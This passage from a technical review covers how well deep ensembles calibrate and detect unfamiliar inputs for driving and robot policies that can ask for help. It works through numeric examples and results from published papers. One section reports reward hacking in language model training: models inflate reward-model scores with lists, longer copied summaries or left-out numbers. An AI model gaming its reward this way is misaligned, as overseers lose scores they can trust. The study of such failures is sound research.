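The ensemble's calibration advantage is largest in the hardest cases. On CIFAR-10, MC-dropout had a slightly lower median calibration error, but its upper-quartile error was 17.4 points, compared with 11.0 for the ensemble. The ensemble was also the most accurate method on the altered images. Adding members helped up to 50, the largest size tested, but five gave most of the benefit.

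Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images and mildly altered ones, but fell behind other methods as the alterations became stronger. Its single temperature is fitted on unaltered images and doesn't adjust when an image is altered, for example by fog. The last-layer methods were no better than a single network on CIFAR-10. This suggests caution about ensembles that save compute by sharing most of their layers, although Ovadia and colleagues did not test those.

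Other tasks gave less consistent results. In one test, models predicted whether people would click on an advertisement, and the researchers created the shift by replacing some input categories with random ones. The ensemble's median ECE was 10.0 points, slightly worse than a single network's 9.7, and MC-dropout did best with 8.5. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, the variational network performed best under strong shifts, although it was the least accurate on ordinary digits. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods on digits does not reflect the ranking elsewhere. Many of the uncertainty tests described earlier used digits, including the one on NotMNIST letters.

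Ensembles could still be wrong even when their confidence was high. In a test on DNA sequences, the networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria and then received sequences from both those classes and 60 unknown ones. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a deep ensemble on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on images altered at strength five, the strongest level. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.7 to 20.6 points. If all of the calibration error at strength five was overconfidence, average confidence was about 78%, which means it fell by only about 17 points while accuracy fell by 38. The ensemble was still better calibrated than a single network, MC-dropout or a batch ensemble of the same design. But an engineer who used its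 confidence to estimate the risk of a wrong turn in thick fog would badly underestimate that risk.

### Whether disagreement adds anything

Tests in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found little support for the usual explanation of these results, which is that the members of an ensemble disagree more on unfamiliar images and this lowers the confidence of their average.

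They measured the uncertainty of a set of probabilities p as 1 minus the sum of p². With this measure,

ensemble's uncertainty = average of the members' uncertainties + disagreement,

where disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the options. Suppose one member gives left 90% and right 10%, and another gives each 50%. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction is 70% left and 30% right, with an uncertainty of 0.42. The disagreement is the difference, 0.08.

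The researchers trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five members. They tested these on ordinary images and on shifted ones, some newly collected, some from a different source and some artificially altered. As expected, the members disagreed more on the shifted images. But when the researchers compared ordinary and shifted images with the same average uncertainty per member, the amount of disagreement was nearly the same. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or were not statistically significant.

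In the example, the group would be all images for which the members' uncertainties average 0.34. In tests by Abe and colleagues, disagreement within such a group was about as high on foggy images as on images taken in clear weather, so it was not a separate sign of unfamiliarity. Disagreement rose under shift because each member's uncertainty rose, and members with higher uncertainty also tend to differ more.

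Another interpretation, from Abe and colleagues, is that disagreement measures how much averaging the members' predictions improves the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the options, so lower is better. If the correct answer is left, the two members in the example score 0.02 and 0.50, an average of 0.26, while their averaged prediction scores 0.18. The improvement of 0.08 equals the disagreement, and this equality holds for any ensemble.

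Making a single network larger helped on much the same images as ensembling did. An ensemble of four standard networks had almost the same Brier scores as one wider network, about 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on newly collected ones. The researchers calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one standard network for each image. The correlation between these improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as the researchers would expect between two ensembles with matching performance.

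The researchers also examined whether ensembles lose less performance under shift than single networks. For 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, accuracy on familiar images closely predicted accuracy on shifted ones. An ensemble that resisted shift unusually well would lie above this trend line. The ensembles were more accurate than their members but lay on the same line. The result was the same for Brier scores and for ensembles that mixed different network designs. The researchers could not make this comparison for ECE, because a network's ECE on familiar images hardly predicted its ECE on shifted ones.

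Abe and colleagues conclude that ensembles have no special resistance to distribution shift. They still recommend ensembles as a convenient and reliable way to improve a network, because training one larger network to the same standard isn't always easy. They advise against assuming that disagreement among an ensemble's members separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### How far the objection reaches

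Ovadia and colleagues had also doubled the width of the single network and of the MC-dropout network, and neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium or strong alterations. This doesn't contradict the later result, because Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a larger network chosen to perform equally well. But the earlier result does suggest that an engineer can't count on replacing an ensemble by adding units to a single network.

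The objection is strongest for policies that choose from a list of actions, where every network already outputs probabilities. The policies in EnsembleDAgger learn from squared error and output only a steering angle, so a single network, however large, provides no measure of uncertainty. Disagreement between networks may be redundant when a better-known score is available, but it is the only uncertainty score available for these policies.

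Most photographs in CIFAR-10 have one right label, so they include few cases like the fork, where every member is unsure but the members agree. Measuring disagreement should be most useful in such cases. In Klein's test, disagreement usually ranked unfamiliar images above ambiguous digits, whereas the members' individual uncertainty would probably have been high for both. The shifted photographs also belonged to the same classes as the training data, so the results may not carry over to situations where none of the known answers is right.

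The ensemble that predicts familiar inputs best is not always the best at distinguishing them from unfamiliar ones. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks. With 10 or 20 members, the Bayesian ensembles had a higher AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs but predicted familiar data less well. The best method also varied with the dataset and network type, and on one dataset a non-Bayesian ensemble with averaged weights had the highest AUROC.

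*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) notes that methods for training members to disagree more have shown no consistent benefit in deep ensembles, and that their possible harm often goes unnoticed. More disagreement would be useful when the car is on the shoulder, but making two members disagree in the lane means at least one of them steers worse.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

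It is still unclear how much of an ensemble's advantage comes from having several networks and how much from the extra computation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, reports that ensembles degraded most gradually under shift in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues. But it recommends comparing methods that use the same amount of computation.

An ensemble isn't always better calibrated than its members. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) points to conflicting evidence on this. One reason is that averaging tends to lower confidence even when the members' confidence was already right. Suppose each of five members is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. If they sometimes favour different answers, the averaged prediction might be right 92% of the time with a confidence of 86%. The ensemble then has a calibration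 error of 6 points, although each member had none. On foggy images, where the members are overconfident, the same averaging reduces the calibration error.

For predictions of a quantity, the equivalent test is whether an interval contains the true value as often as it should. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) measured this coverage on seven engineering datasets. Under familiar conditions, a deep ensemble's intervals contained the true value 96% of the time on average and at least 92% of the time on every dataset, close to the target. Mild shift lowered coverage across the methods tested, and strong shift made it collapse. Conformal methods had the best coverage under familiar conditions, but they also failed under strong shift, where no method that must answer for every input kept its intended coverage. A car that can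 hand control to its driver doesn't have to act on such unreliable predictions, provided that its uncertainty score still rises under shift.

Ensembles that need less compute give mixed results. Thuy and Benoit found a batch ensemble as good as a deep ensemble on images of industrial parts, but *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found it clearly worse on CIFAR-10, with uncertainty closer to that of a single network. The two studies used different networks and images, and together they suggest testing a batch ensemble on the intended task before relying on it.

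Large pretrained models are harder to ensemble because training five of them separately takes a lot of compute, so engineers usually fine-tune a single pretrained model instead. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) observes that members fine-tuned from the same model tend to settle near the same solution and lack the differences that make an ensemble useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained models for satellite images by training small classifiers on their outputs. Under heavy cloud, one model had an ECE of 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after. An ensemble of the small classifiers reduced the error only partly. A Gaussian process classifier roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

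Ensembles of separately trained networks are therefore still a strong choice for moderately sized networks, but no recent comparison shows that they stay calibrated under strong shift.

### Planning with an ensemble on unfamiliar roads

In all of these tests, a wrong answer on one image has no effect on the next, whereas a driving policy's errors compound, so even a modest loss of accuracy can lead to a crash. But the policy can also use its uncertainty to choose a safer action before it needs to ask for help.

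*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) uses an ensemble in this way. Its method, Robust Imitative Planning, plans a path of several future positions instead of choosing a single steering angle.

1. The program trains several networks on recordings of an expert. Each network estimates how likely the expert would be to follow a given path in the current scene.
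2. In use, every network scores each possible path by the logarithm of this probability.
3. The program combines the scores for each path by taking either the lowest or the average.
4. It searches for the path with the best combined score that also leads towards the destination.

Suppose three networks score three paths at a roundabout, and all three paths lead to the right exit.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest | Average |
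|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | −6.0 |
| B | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −6.0 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | −3.3 |

A car that followed network 1 alone would take path A, and one that followed network 2 alone would take path B. Path C has the best combined score under both rules, and no network rates it as very unlikely. The two rules would disagree if there were a fourth path with scores of −1, −1 and −7. It would have the best average, −3, but the pessimistic rule would still choose C because the fourth path's lowest score is −7.

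The pessimistic rule resembles the minimum rule of Cohen and colleagues, but this one searches for a path that all the networks rate as acceptable in cases where their learner would ask for help.

To test the method, the researchers built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the simulator CARLA. The networks learned from a program driving in one town, then drove through scenes that town lacked, including roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles. The table gives the share of trips completed without an infraction.

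| Method | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74.3% | 47.1% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 68.6% | 50.9% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87.1% | 62.7% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The row for the highest score is a useful control because that method also uses several networks, but rates each path by the highest score any of them gives it. It did no better overall than the single model, so the benefit comes from avoiding paths to which some networks give low scores, not just from training more networks. The results do not show whether using the lowest score is better than using the average, because the standard errors are as large as 23 points. Averaging logarithms is also fairly cautious, since one very low score pulls the average down.

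The comparison with other driving systems shows why a test needs unfamiliar scenes. On an established CARLA test that used a second town, the single model and another system, Learning by Cheating, both had success rates of almost 100%. At the CARNOVEL roundabouts, the single model's success rate was 20% and Learning by Cheating's was 8%. A version of Learning by Cheating that received the simulator's exact state completed 65% of trips in the busy town, as many as the best ensemble. It completed none at the roundabouts, where it had never learned to drive, even though it had exact information about where everything was.

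A planning shortcut failed in the same way. Filos and colleagues had the planner choose from 64 typical paths taken from the recordings, which was 20 times faster than a free search. This worked as well as the free search on familiar roads but was not useful in new scenes, probably because those scenes required paths that the recordings did not contain.

### Asking for demonstrations in new scenes

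Even the best version failed at more than half of the roundabouts, so Filos and colleagues added a rule for asking for help. The uncertainty score is the variance of the networks' scores for the chosen path. For path C it is 0.22, and for path A it would be 12.7. The planner already avoids paths on which the networks differ, so a high variance means the planner could find no better path.

However, the variance does not reveal when all the networks give even the best available path a low likelihood of being taken by an expert. If they all gave that path a score of −20, for example, the variance would be zero. Checking the level of the score as well as its variance might help, but Filos and colleagues found that the single model's level alone could not predict crashes.

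They collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the uncertainty four seconds before each one, early enough for a warning to be useful to an attentive driver. They report that the ensemble's variance was a useful warning sign, while the single model's score for its own path was not.

In the adaptive version, AdaRIP, the car asks for a demonstration when the variance exceeds a threshold, and the program uses that demonstration to update the networks during the drive. The engineer sets the threshold to allow a chosen rate of missed failures. Limiting missed failures is closer to what a passenger wants than limiting false alarms, as conformal prediction does, but it requires examples of crashes and does not limit the number of unnecessary requests.

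On the tasks that had been hardest, AdaRIP's success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. The expert was again a program that could answer at any moment. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need many demonstrations, and that updating the networks can make them forget what they learned before. A car that learned to handle roundabouts might get worse at ordinary junctions, so tests should include the old roads as well as the new ones.

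### Yielding control without practice

AdaRIP's threshold depends on crashes in the kind of scene where the car will drive. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has no such experience of the tasks it will face. The learner masters its training tasks without ever working with an expert. It then faces unfamiliar tasks with an expert available, and at every step a separate rule decides whether the learner or the expert acts.

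YRC-Bench is a benchmark with 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions. The expert is a trained policy or a program. The score is the task reward minus a penalty for each step the expert takes. Suppose the expert alone earns 100 points in 50 steps, or 2 points per step, and the penalty is half of that, 1 point per step. If the expert acts on 20 steps and the learner and expert together earn 90 points, the score is 90 − 20 = 70. If the expert does everything, the score is 100 − 50 = 50. The benchmark combines the scores for several penalties into one figure.

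The engineer has to choose a threshold before seeing any of the new tasks, so Danesh and colleagues simulate this situation with the data they already have.

1. The program trains a weaker learner on only a few of the training tasks.
2. The finished learner plays the part of the expert.
3. The two share control on the full set of training tasks, and the program keeps the threshold with the best result.

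For the car, this would mean training a second policy on a few streets and having the finished policy take over when it needs help on the others. This works only if the second policy struggles about as much on those other streets as the finished policy will in the new conditions, so the engineer needs a rough idea of how badly the finished policy will do. Danesh and colleagues excluded several environments where they could not achieve this match, and the approach performed poorly in many of them, so their results probably make it look somewhat better than it is.

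They compared 23 methods. Some ask for help when the learner's action probabilities are uncertain, measured in five ways. Others use Deep SVDD, a network trained to map familiar inputs close to one point, and treat inputs that land far from it as unfamiliar. The simplest methods ask at random, one of them with a probability tuned through the rehearsal. No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a tuned probability was among the strongest.

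That result should seriously concern anyone designing a warning score, but it has a possible explanation. If a learner is about equally helpless at every step of a new task, how often the expert acts matters, but the timing doesn't. Timing matters more when trouble is concentrated in a few places, such as a patch of gravel on an otherwise familiar road. The penalty for help also counts only the expert's steps, so a random rule gets no extra penalty for switching control back and forth, even though a person would find that exhausting.

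To find the weak point, the researchers gave parts of the methods access to the test tasks. Choosing the threshold with perfect information made little difference in most environments. Replacing the threshold rule with a network trained with the expert on the test tasks gave a large improvement in 10 of the 19. Better timing of requests for help could therefore improve results considerably in about half of the environments, but a single threshold on one of these scores did not achieve this.

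The trained rule also did better in 15 environments when it could use the raw observation, such as the camera image, instead of only the learner's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that a learner trained only to do a task does not develop uncertainty information that is both useful and easy to extract. The scores in this comparison come from single networks, so it is unknown whether an ensemble's disagreement would have beaten random requests.

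## When all members agree and are wrong

An ensemble can warn the driver only if at least one member's output differs from the others. If all five networks have learned the same wrong rule, the disagreement score stays low and the car keeps driving without asking for help.

Suppose the car's camera can see a brake light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, obstacles and the lit brake light appear together, so a network can match the driver's braking by responding to either. A network that waits for the light before braking will hit the obstacle, because the light only comes on once the car brakes. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses a brake light to illustrate this problem, called causal confusion, in which a policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. If the camera couldn't see the light, the network would have to learn from the obstacle.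 Giving a policy more information can therefore make it worse, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*.

### Two weights that training cannot separate

A model with two weights shows when an ensemble would detect this problem. Let x₁ be 1 when there is an obstacle, x₂ be 1 when the light is on, and y be 1 when the driver brakes fully. In every recorded image, x₁ = x₂ = y. Each member predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error.

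Because the two inputs are always equal, each training step adds the same amount to both weights. Their sum moves to 1, which fits the data perfectly, but their difference d = w₁ − w₂ never changes. After training,

w₁ = (1 + d)/2 and w₂ = (1 − d)/2.

Suppose one member starts with weights of 0.10 and −0.05, so d is 0.15, and another starts with −0.08 and 0.04, so d is −0.12. After training, the first member's weights are 0.575 and 0.425, and the second's are 0.44 and 0.56. Both members match the driver on every recorded image. At the new input (1, 0), an obstacle with the light off, they brake at 57.5% and 44% of full strength, while the driver would brake fully.

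If the starting weights are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s, then d has a standard deviation of s√2. The prediction at (1, 0) is (1 + d)/2, so its standard deviation is s/√2, which is 0.07 for s = 0.1 and 0.71 for s = 1. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, an error of 0.5. With the smaller starting weights, that error is about seven times the spread, so the members agree closely on a wrong answer. With the larger ones, they disagree widely, even though the training data gives them the same information about the obstacle.

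More recordings of the same kind would not change either spread. One label at (1, 0) would be enough to set w₁ to 1 and leave w₂ at 0.

As in the earlier example of two steering networks, weight decay removes the disagreement without adding knowledge. If d shrinks by 0.5% per step, then after 1,000 steps it is 0.7% of its starting value, the spread for s = 1 has fallen from 0.71 to 0.005, and every member brakes at about half strength.

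The starting weights are in effect an assumption about the world. A Bayesian who gave the weights the same spread before seeing the recordings would have exactly the spread s/√2 afterwards. But engineers usually choose the starting weights to make training run smoothly, not to express beliefs about obstacles and brake lights.

### What carries over to deep networks

Deep networks also have combinations of weights that the recordings do not determine, and members' disagreement there depends on how training started and proceeded. But the difference between two features' effects no longer stays constant during training. Each effect is a product of weights in several layers, and an effect that starts larger grows faster. A member may therefore end up relying almost entirely on one feature.

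This helps if some members rely on the obstacle and others on the light. But Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that training tends to favour simple, prominent features, even across separately trained networks. A light that is always in the same part of the image is easier to learn than obstacles of many shapes, so all five members might rely on the light and confidently predict no braking.

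Adding members doesn't correct a shared error of this kind. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studied models with random, fixed hidden units and a trained output layer. When each model has more than enough units to fit the data, an infinite ensemble gives the same average prediction at every input as one infinitely wide model. The two-weight example behaves similarly, since its average of 0.5 is also the prediction of a single model that starts with both weights at zero. The proof does not cover networks that learn their own features.

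Experiments in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) suggest that most of the epistemic uncertainty comes from the randomness of training, which a deep ensemble captures. This could explain why ensembles often work even though they depend on their starting weights.

But randomness in training can't reveal an error that every training run makes. *Position* (2025) shows that such a bias can also make an ensemble's own error look like noise. Suppose every member is too simple to follow a sharp bend and steers 3 degrees too little. The members barely disagree, but the variance each one predicts rises towards 9, the squared error. A learner that ignores predicted variance, as it should at the fork, would miss the only sign of this error.

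Low disagreement is better evidence of low error on familiar roads than on unfamiliar ones. If two networks are each wrong on 10% of images, they could disagree on 0% to 20% of them. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that on new images of the same kind as the training data, the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate. Its explanation requires good calibration, which ensembles lose when the images differ greatly from the training data.

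### Agents that ask after the mistake

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of demonstrations. In goal misgeneralization, the agent learns a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help would reduce the damage.

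The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and continue to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on levels where the coin could be anywhere, acted as the expert and supplied an action whenever the first agent asked for help. They ran each method on 1,000 levels.

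Five of the methods measured uncertainty from the agent's action probabilities. All five did better than an agent with no help, but the agent mostly asked for help at the wall, after missing the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Asking equally often but at random times worked significantly better, probably because some of those requests came while the coin was still ahead.

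The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, the novelty detector from the previous section. It did barely better than the action probabilities when applied to the game's images, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did about as well as random requests when applied to the agent's internal features, but its requests still had no apparent connection with the coin being in the middle.

To see why, Trinh and colleagues trained two request rules directly on the test levels, which a real system could not do. Both did far better than every other method. The rule given the images triggered help requests on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and on none when it wasn't. The rule given only the agent's internal features triggered requests on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without. Most of these requests occurred near ledges, where the coin was often located in the test levels.

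Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. In training, running to the right always led to the reward, so the agent didn't need to recognise the coin. If its features don't change when the coin moves, no uncertainty score computed from them can detect the move.

The coin experiment tested a single agent, not an ensemble. Several agents would disagree about the coin only if some had learned to represent it, and nothing in the training levels would lead them to. An ensemble could therefore miss the coin too, although this experiment can't confirm it.

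### Reward models that share their errors

Inputs crafted to mislead one network often mislead others, even ones trained separately. Agreement between members is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with an image. Misleading inputs can also arise without an attacker, because a program that searches for high-scoring inputs tends to find ones whose scores are wrongly high.

This happens in language model training. A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to score answers, and a language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. In reward hacking, the language model exploits errors in the reward model, so the scores rise but the answers don't improve.

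In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested ensembles as a remedy. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text it saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, the models' accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

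The reward models disagreed much more about answers that one of them had picked as the best of several. Models from a different pretraining run than the one that picked gave these answers significantly lower scores, while models from the same run also overrated them. On two of the three tasks, models from different pretraining runs picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time.

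The researchers then built ensembles of five and used them to pick summaries. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model.

| Reward model | Preferred summaries |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuned from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretraining runs | 90% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors. A separate language model used as a judge also favoured the ensembles, but it revealed more reward hacking when the language model was trained on the scores.

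Ensemble members sometimes agreed on bad answers even when they came from different pretraining runs. When the language model was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human comparison data. When it was trained for summary quality, its summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Training for factual accuracy made the summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong.

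Eisenstein and colleagues combined the reward models' scores in several ways, including taking the lowest and subtracting the standard deviation from the average, and found only small differences between the methods. Cautious rules like these work only if at least one model gives a bad answer a low score. The researchers suggest that training moved the answers far from the comparison data, and that all the reward models then extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

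More recent methods mostly reduce the computing resources that reward ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including a shared network with several output heads, a small set of extra weights for each member (LoRA), and averaging the weights of several reward models. LoRA ensembles prevented reward hacking better than ensembles of output heads. But as Eisenstein and colleagues note, work on LoRA and weight averaging has used members from a single pretraining run, so the members can share that run's errors. Five robot policies fine-tuned from one pretrained model would have the same weakness.

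### Smaller disagreement in larger networks

Disagreement can also shrink as the networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with an ensemble whose members are each the average of M independent networks. The variance between these members is 1/M of the variance between single networks. On the gravel shoulder, where five single networks had a variance of 23.6, averages of four networks would have a variance of about 5.9, and averages of 100 about 0.24. The networks within each group still disagree, but a score that compares only the groups' averages doesn't include that disagreement.

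Kirsch confirmed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As he combined them into fewer, larger groups, the disagreement between groups fell and became less useful for distinguishing photographs of house numbers from familiar images.

He then suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble by averaging over many internal parts. In tests on handwritten digits, ensembles of ten wider networks disagreed less than ensembles of ten narrower ones, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Accuracy hardly changed, and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images improved slightly. So wider networks may still score unfamiliar images above familiar ones, even when all their scores fall below a threshold set for narrower networks. An engineer who replaces the car's networks with wider ones should set the threshold again.

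The reason for the shrinkage is less certain. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by switching off different weights, and these recovered much of the lost disagreement. But their averaged prediction was worse than the original network's at detecting unfamiliar images, and similar experiments with large pretrained image models gave mixed results. Kirsch says the evidence is consistent with internal averaging but does not prove it.

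Smaller disagreement can also mean that there is less left to learn. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a visible part, which shows up as disagreement within an ensemble, and an invisible part, which does not. Both shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. Suppose a small model has 1.0 units of epistemic uncertainty, of which 0.2 are visible, and a large one has 0.4, of which 0.12 are visible. Disagreement has fallen by 40%, but the visible share has risen from 20% to 30%. That would be an improvement on average, although every member could still be wrong on some rare inputs.

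### Adding a fixed random network

One remedy, from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), makes the assumptions behind the disagreement explicit by adding a second network to each member. This prior network has fixed random weights, and the first network is trained so that the sum of the two outputs fits the data. The members then agree where there is data, while their different prior networks can keep them apart elsewhere.

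In the two-weight model, the fixed weights are p₁ and p₂, and the other two weights are trained with a little weight decay. The trained weights become almost equal, each about half of the remainder needed to fit the data, (1 − p₁ − p₂)/2. The prediction at (1, 0) is about (1 + p₁ − p₂)/2. If the fixed weights have standard deviation s, the spread is again s/√2, but weight decay no longer removes it. Osband and colleagues prove that for linear models with Gaussian noise, the method gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if matching noise is added to each member's training labels.

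Their experiments concern exploration, where agreement can also be misleading. If an agent has never received a reward, all members of an ordinary ensemble may predict zero reward everywhere, even in places it has never been. The researchers used a game in which only one sequence of up to 60 moves earned the reward, and every correct move before the last carried a small penalty. Only the ensemble with prior networks could solve the longer versions in a reasonable time. It was also the only method tested that learned to swing up and balance a pole when movement was penalized.

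These results do not show that the method asks for help at the right time. The engineer has to choose how large the prior networks' outputs are, and Osband and colleagues leave open what kind of prior to use. A random network may also respond strongly to a change in the sky and hardly at all to a small coin or brake light.

### Training the members to disagree

DivDis, a method by Lee and colleagues, searches for different explanations of the same data. It needs unlabelled images from the new conditions. For the car, it would work as follows.

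1. One shared network feeds two output heads, and both heads learn to match the driver on the recordings.
2. On the unlabelled images, training makes the heads' predictions as close to statistically independent as possible.
3. The driver labels a few of the images on which the heads differ most.
4. The program keeps the head that gets most of these right.

If some of the new images show an obstacle without a brake light, one head can learn to respond to the obstacle and the other to the light. Training encourages the heads to give independent answers because one head could disagree with the other on every new image by reversing its answers, while still using the same feature.

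Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds. In the training data, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The test data also included waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. On the combination with the lowest accuracy, an ordinary ensemble of two was right 34.8% of the time, and DivDis was right 82.4% of the time. Using labels to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so most of the benefit came from training the heads to differ.

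DivDis did worse on a dataset of celebrity faces where the misleading feature did not predict the label perfectly, reaching 55.0% on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for a method tuned on that measure. All the tests used classification, and DivDis chooses a head instead of deciding when to ask for help. It also needs images of the new conditions in advance, which an engineer may have for fog but not for a situation nobody expected. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) takes a similar approach, spreading the members over as many plausible solutions as possible.

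*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the same idea more as a warning. It trains classifiers to label familiar data correctly but disagree with the original model on a new batch. If they can easily do both, the recordings don't determine the answers in the new conditions. An engineer could use this test to find out that a week of drives in a new town needs labels, but because it evaluates a whole batch of data, it can't identify the moment when the driver should take over.

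### Different designs and random questions

Using different network designs may not prevent shared errors, because it doesn't fill gaps in the training data, and the mixed ensembles that Abe and colleagues tested weren't especially robust to distribution shift. The reward-model experiments give more support for using different pretraining for each member, but this requires several pretraining runs, and the members still agreed on some bad answers.

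Questions that don't depend on disagreement can reveal errors that all members share. de Haan and colleagues use expert queries or trial runs to find out which inputs the expert responds to. A simpler option is to add random questions to those the ensemble triggers. If an obstacle is in view with the light off for 50 steps, asking on a random 1% of steps gives a 39% chance of at least one question, and asking on 5% gives a 92% chance. At 25 images a second, however, the 5% rate means 4,500 questions an hour. The driver could answer them after the drive, which would help the car brake next time but wouldn't stop it from hitting this obstacle.

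## Robot policies for which several different actions can be right

An ensemble can also go wrong in the opposite way, when its members disagree although each is right. Suppose the car's route passes a traffic island, and the driver safely went round it on the left on half of the recorded days and on the right on the other half. As at the fork, a network that learns the average would steer between the two routes, here straight at the island. Engineers avoid this with policies that can learn both routes and choose one each time.

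When several actions can be right, ensemble members can disagree even about a situation they have learned well. Suppose a car can pass an island by steering 10 degrees to the left or right, and each of five members chooses either direction with equal probability. All five choose the same direction only once in 16 times, and the variance of their angles averages 80, compared with 23.6 on the gravel shoulder. With a threshold of 50, the learner would usually ask for help at the island, even though the recordings cover it well, and would keep driving on the shoulder without asking.

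The false signal comes from comparing a single action from each member. Comparing whole distributions would show that every member assigns 50% to left and 50% to right, so the mutual information would be zero, as it was at the fork. But these policies output actions without probabilities, and recovering the probabilities takes a lot of computation. Training can also leave one member strongly preferring left and another strongly preferring right. The distributions then differ, so even the mutual information is high, although either plan would work.

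### Policies that generate sequences of actions

During training, a diffusion policy's network learns to predict the noise that has been added, in a random amount, to a sequence of the expert's actions. It makes this prediction from the camera image and the noisy sequence. In use, the program starts from pure noise, and the network removes a little at a time until a usable action sequence remains. Depending on the starting noise, the robot passes on the left or on the right.

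Many recent robot models use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. The network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy sequence should change. The program follows these velocities from noise to action, often in about ten steps.

Both kinds of policy usually generate a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. This makes plain disagreement even harder to interpret, because two plans may be nearly the same for the first few steps and far apart by the thirtieth. The score therefore depends on how much of the plan the program compares.

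### The policy's own training loss as a score

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, replace the ensemble with one diffusion policy and use its training loss to decide when to ask. For an action sequence a and random noise ε, the program forms

√s × a + √(1 − s) × ε,

where s is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the action survives. The score is the network's squared prediction error, averaged over many random values of s and ε. A network that has trained on both routes round the island can repair a noisy pass on either side, so both get a low score. On the shoulder it has had no practice, and its error is likely to be higher. The method works as follows.

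1. The program trains the policy on the demonstrations.
2. It calculates the score of every training example, with 512 random draws for each, and sets the threshold at a high quantile α of these scores, usually 99%.
3. In use, the policy generates an action sequence and the program scores it in the same way.
4. If the score exceeds the threshold at K consecutive steps, the expert takes over and finishes the task. In the experiments, K was 1 or 2.
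5. After every few interventions, the program retrains the policy and resets the threshold.

In a small navigation problem with two routes round a circle, an ensemble's actions varied widely at the point where the routes part. The training loss did not have this problem, but a low loss does not show that an action is right. The program computes the loss on an action that the policy itself generated, so the loss measures how well the action fits what the policy has learned. It can be low even if the policy has learned a wrong rule.

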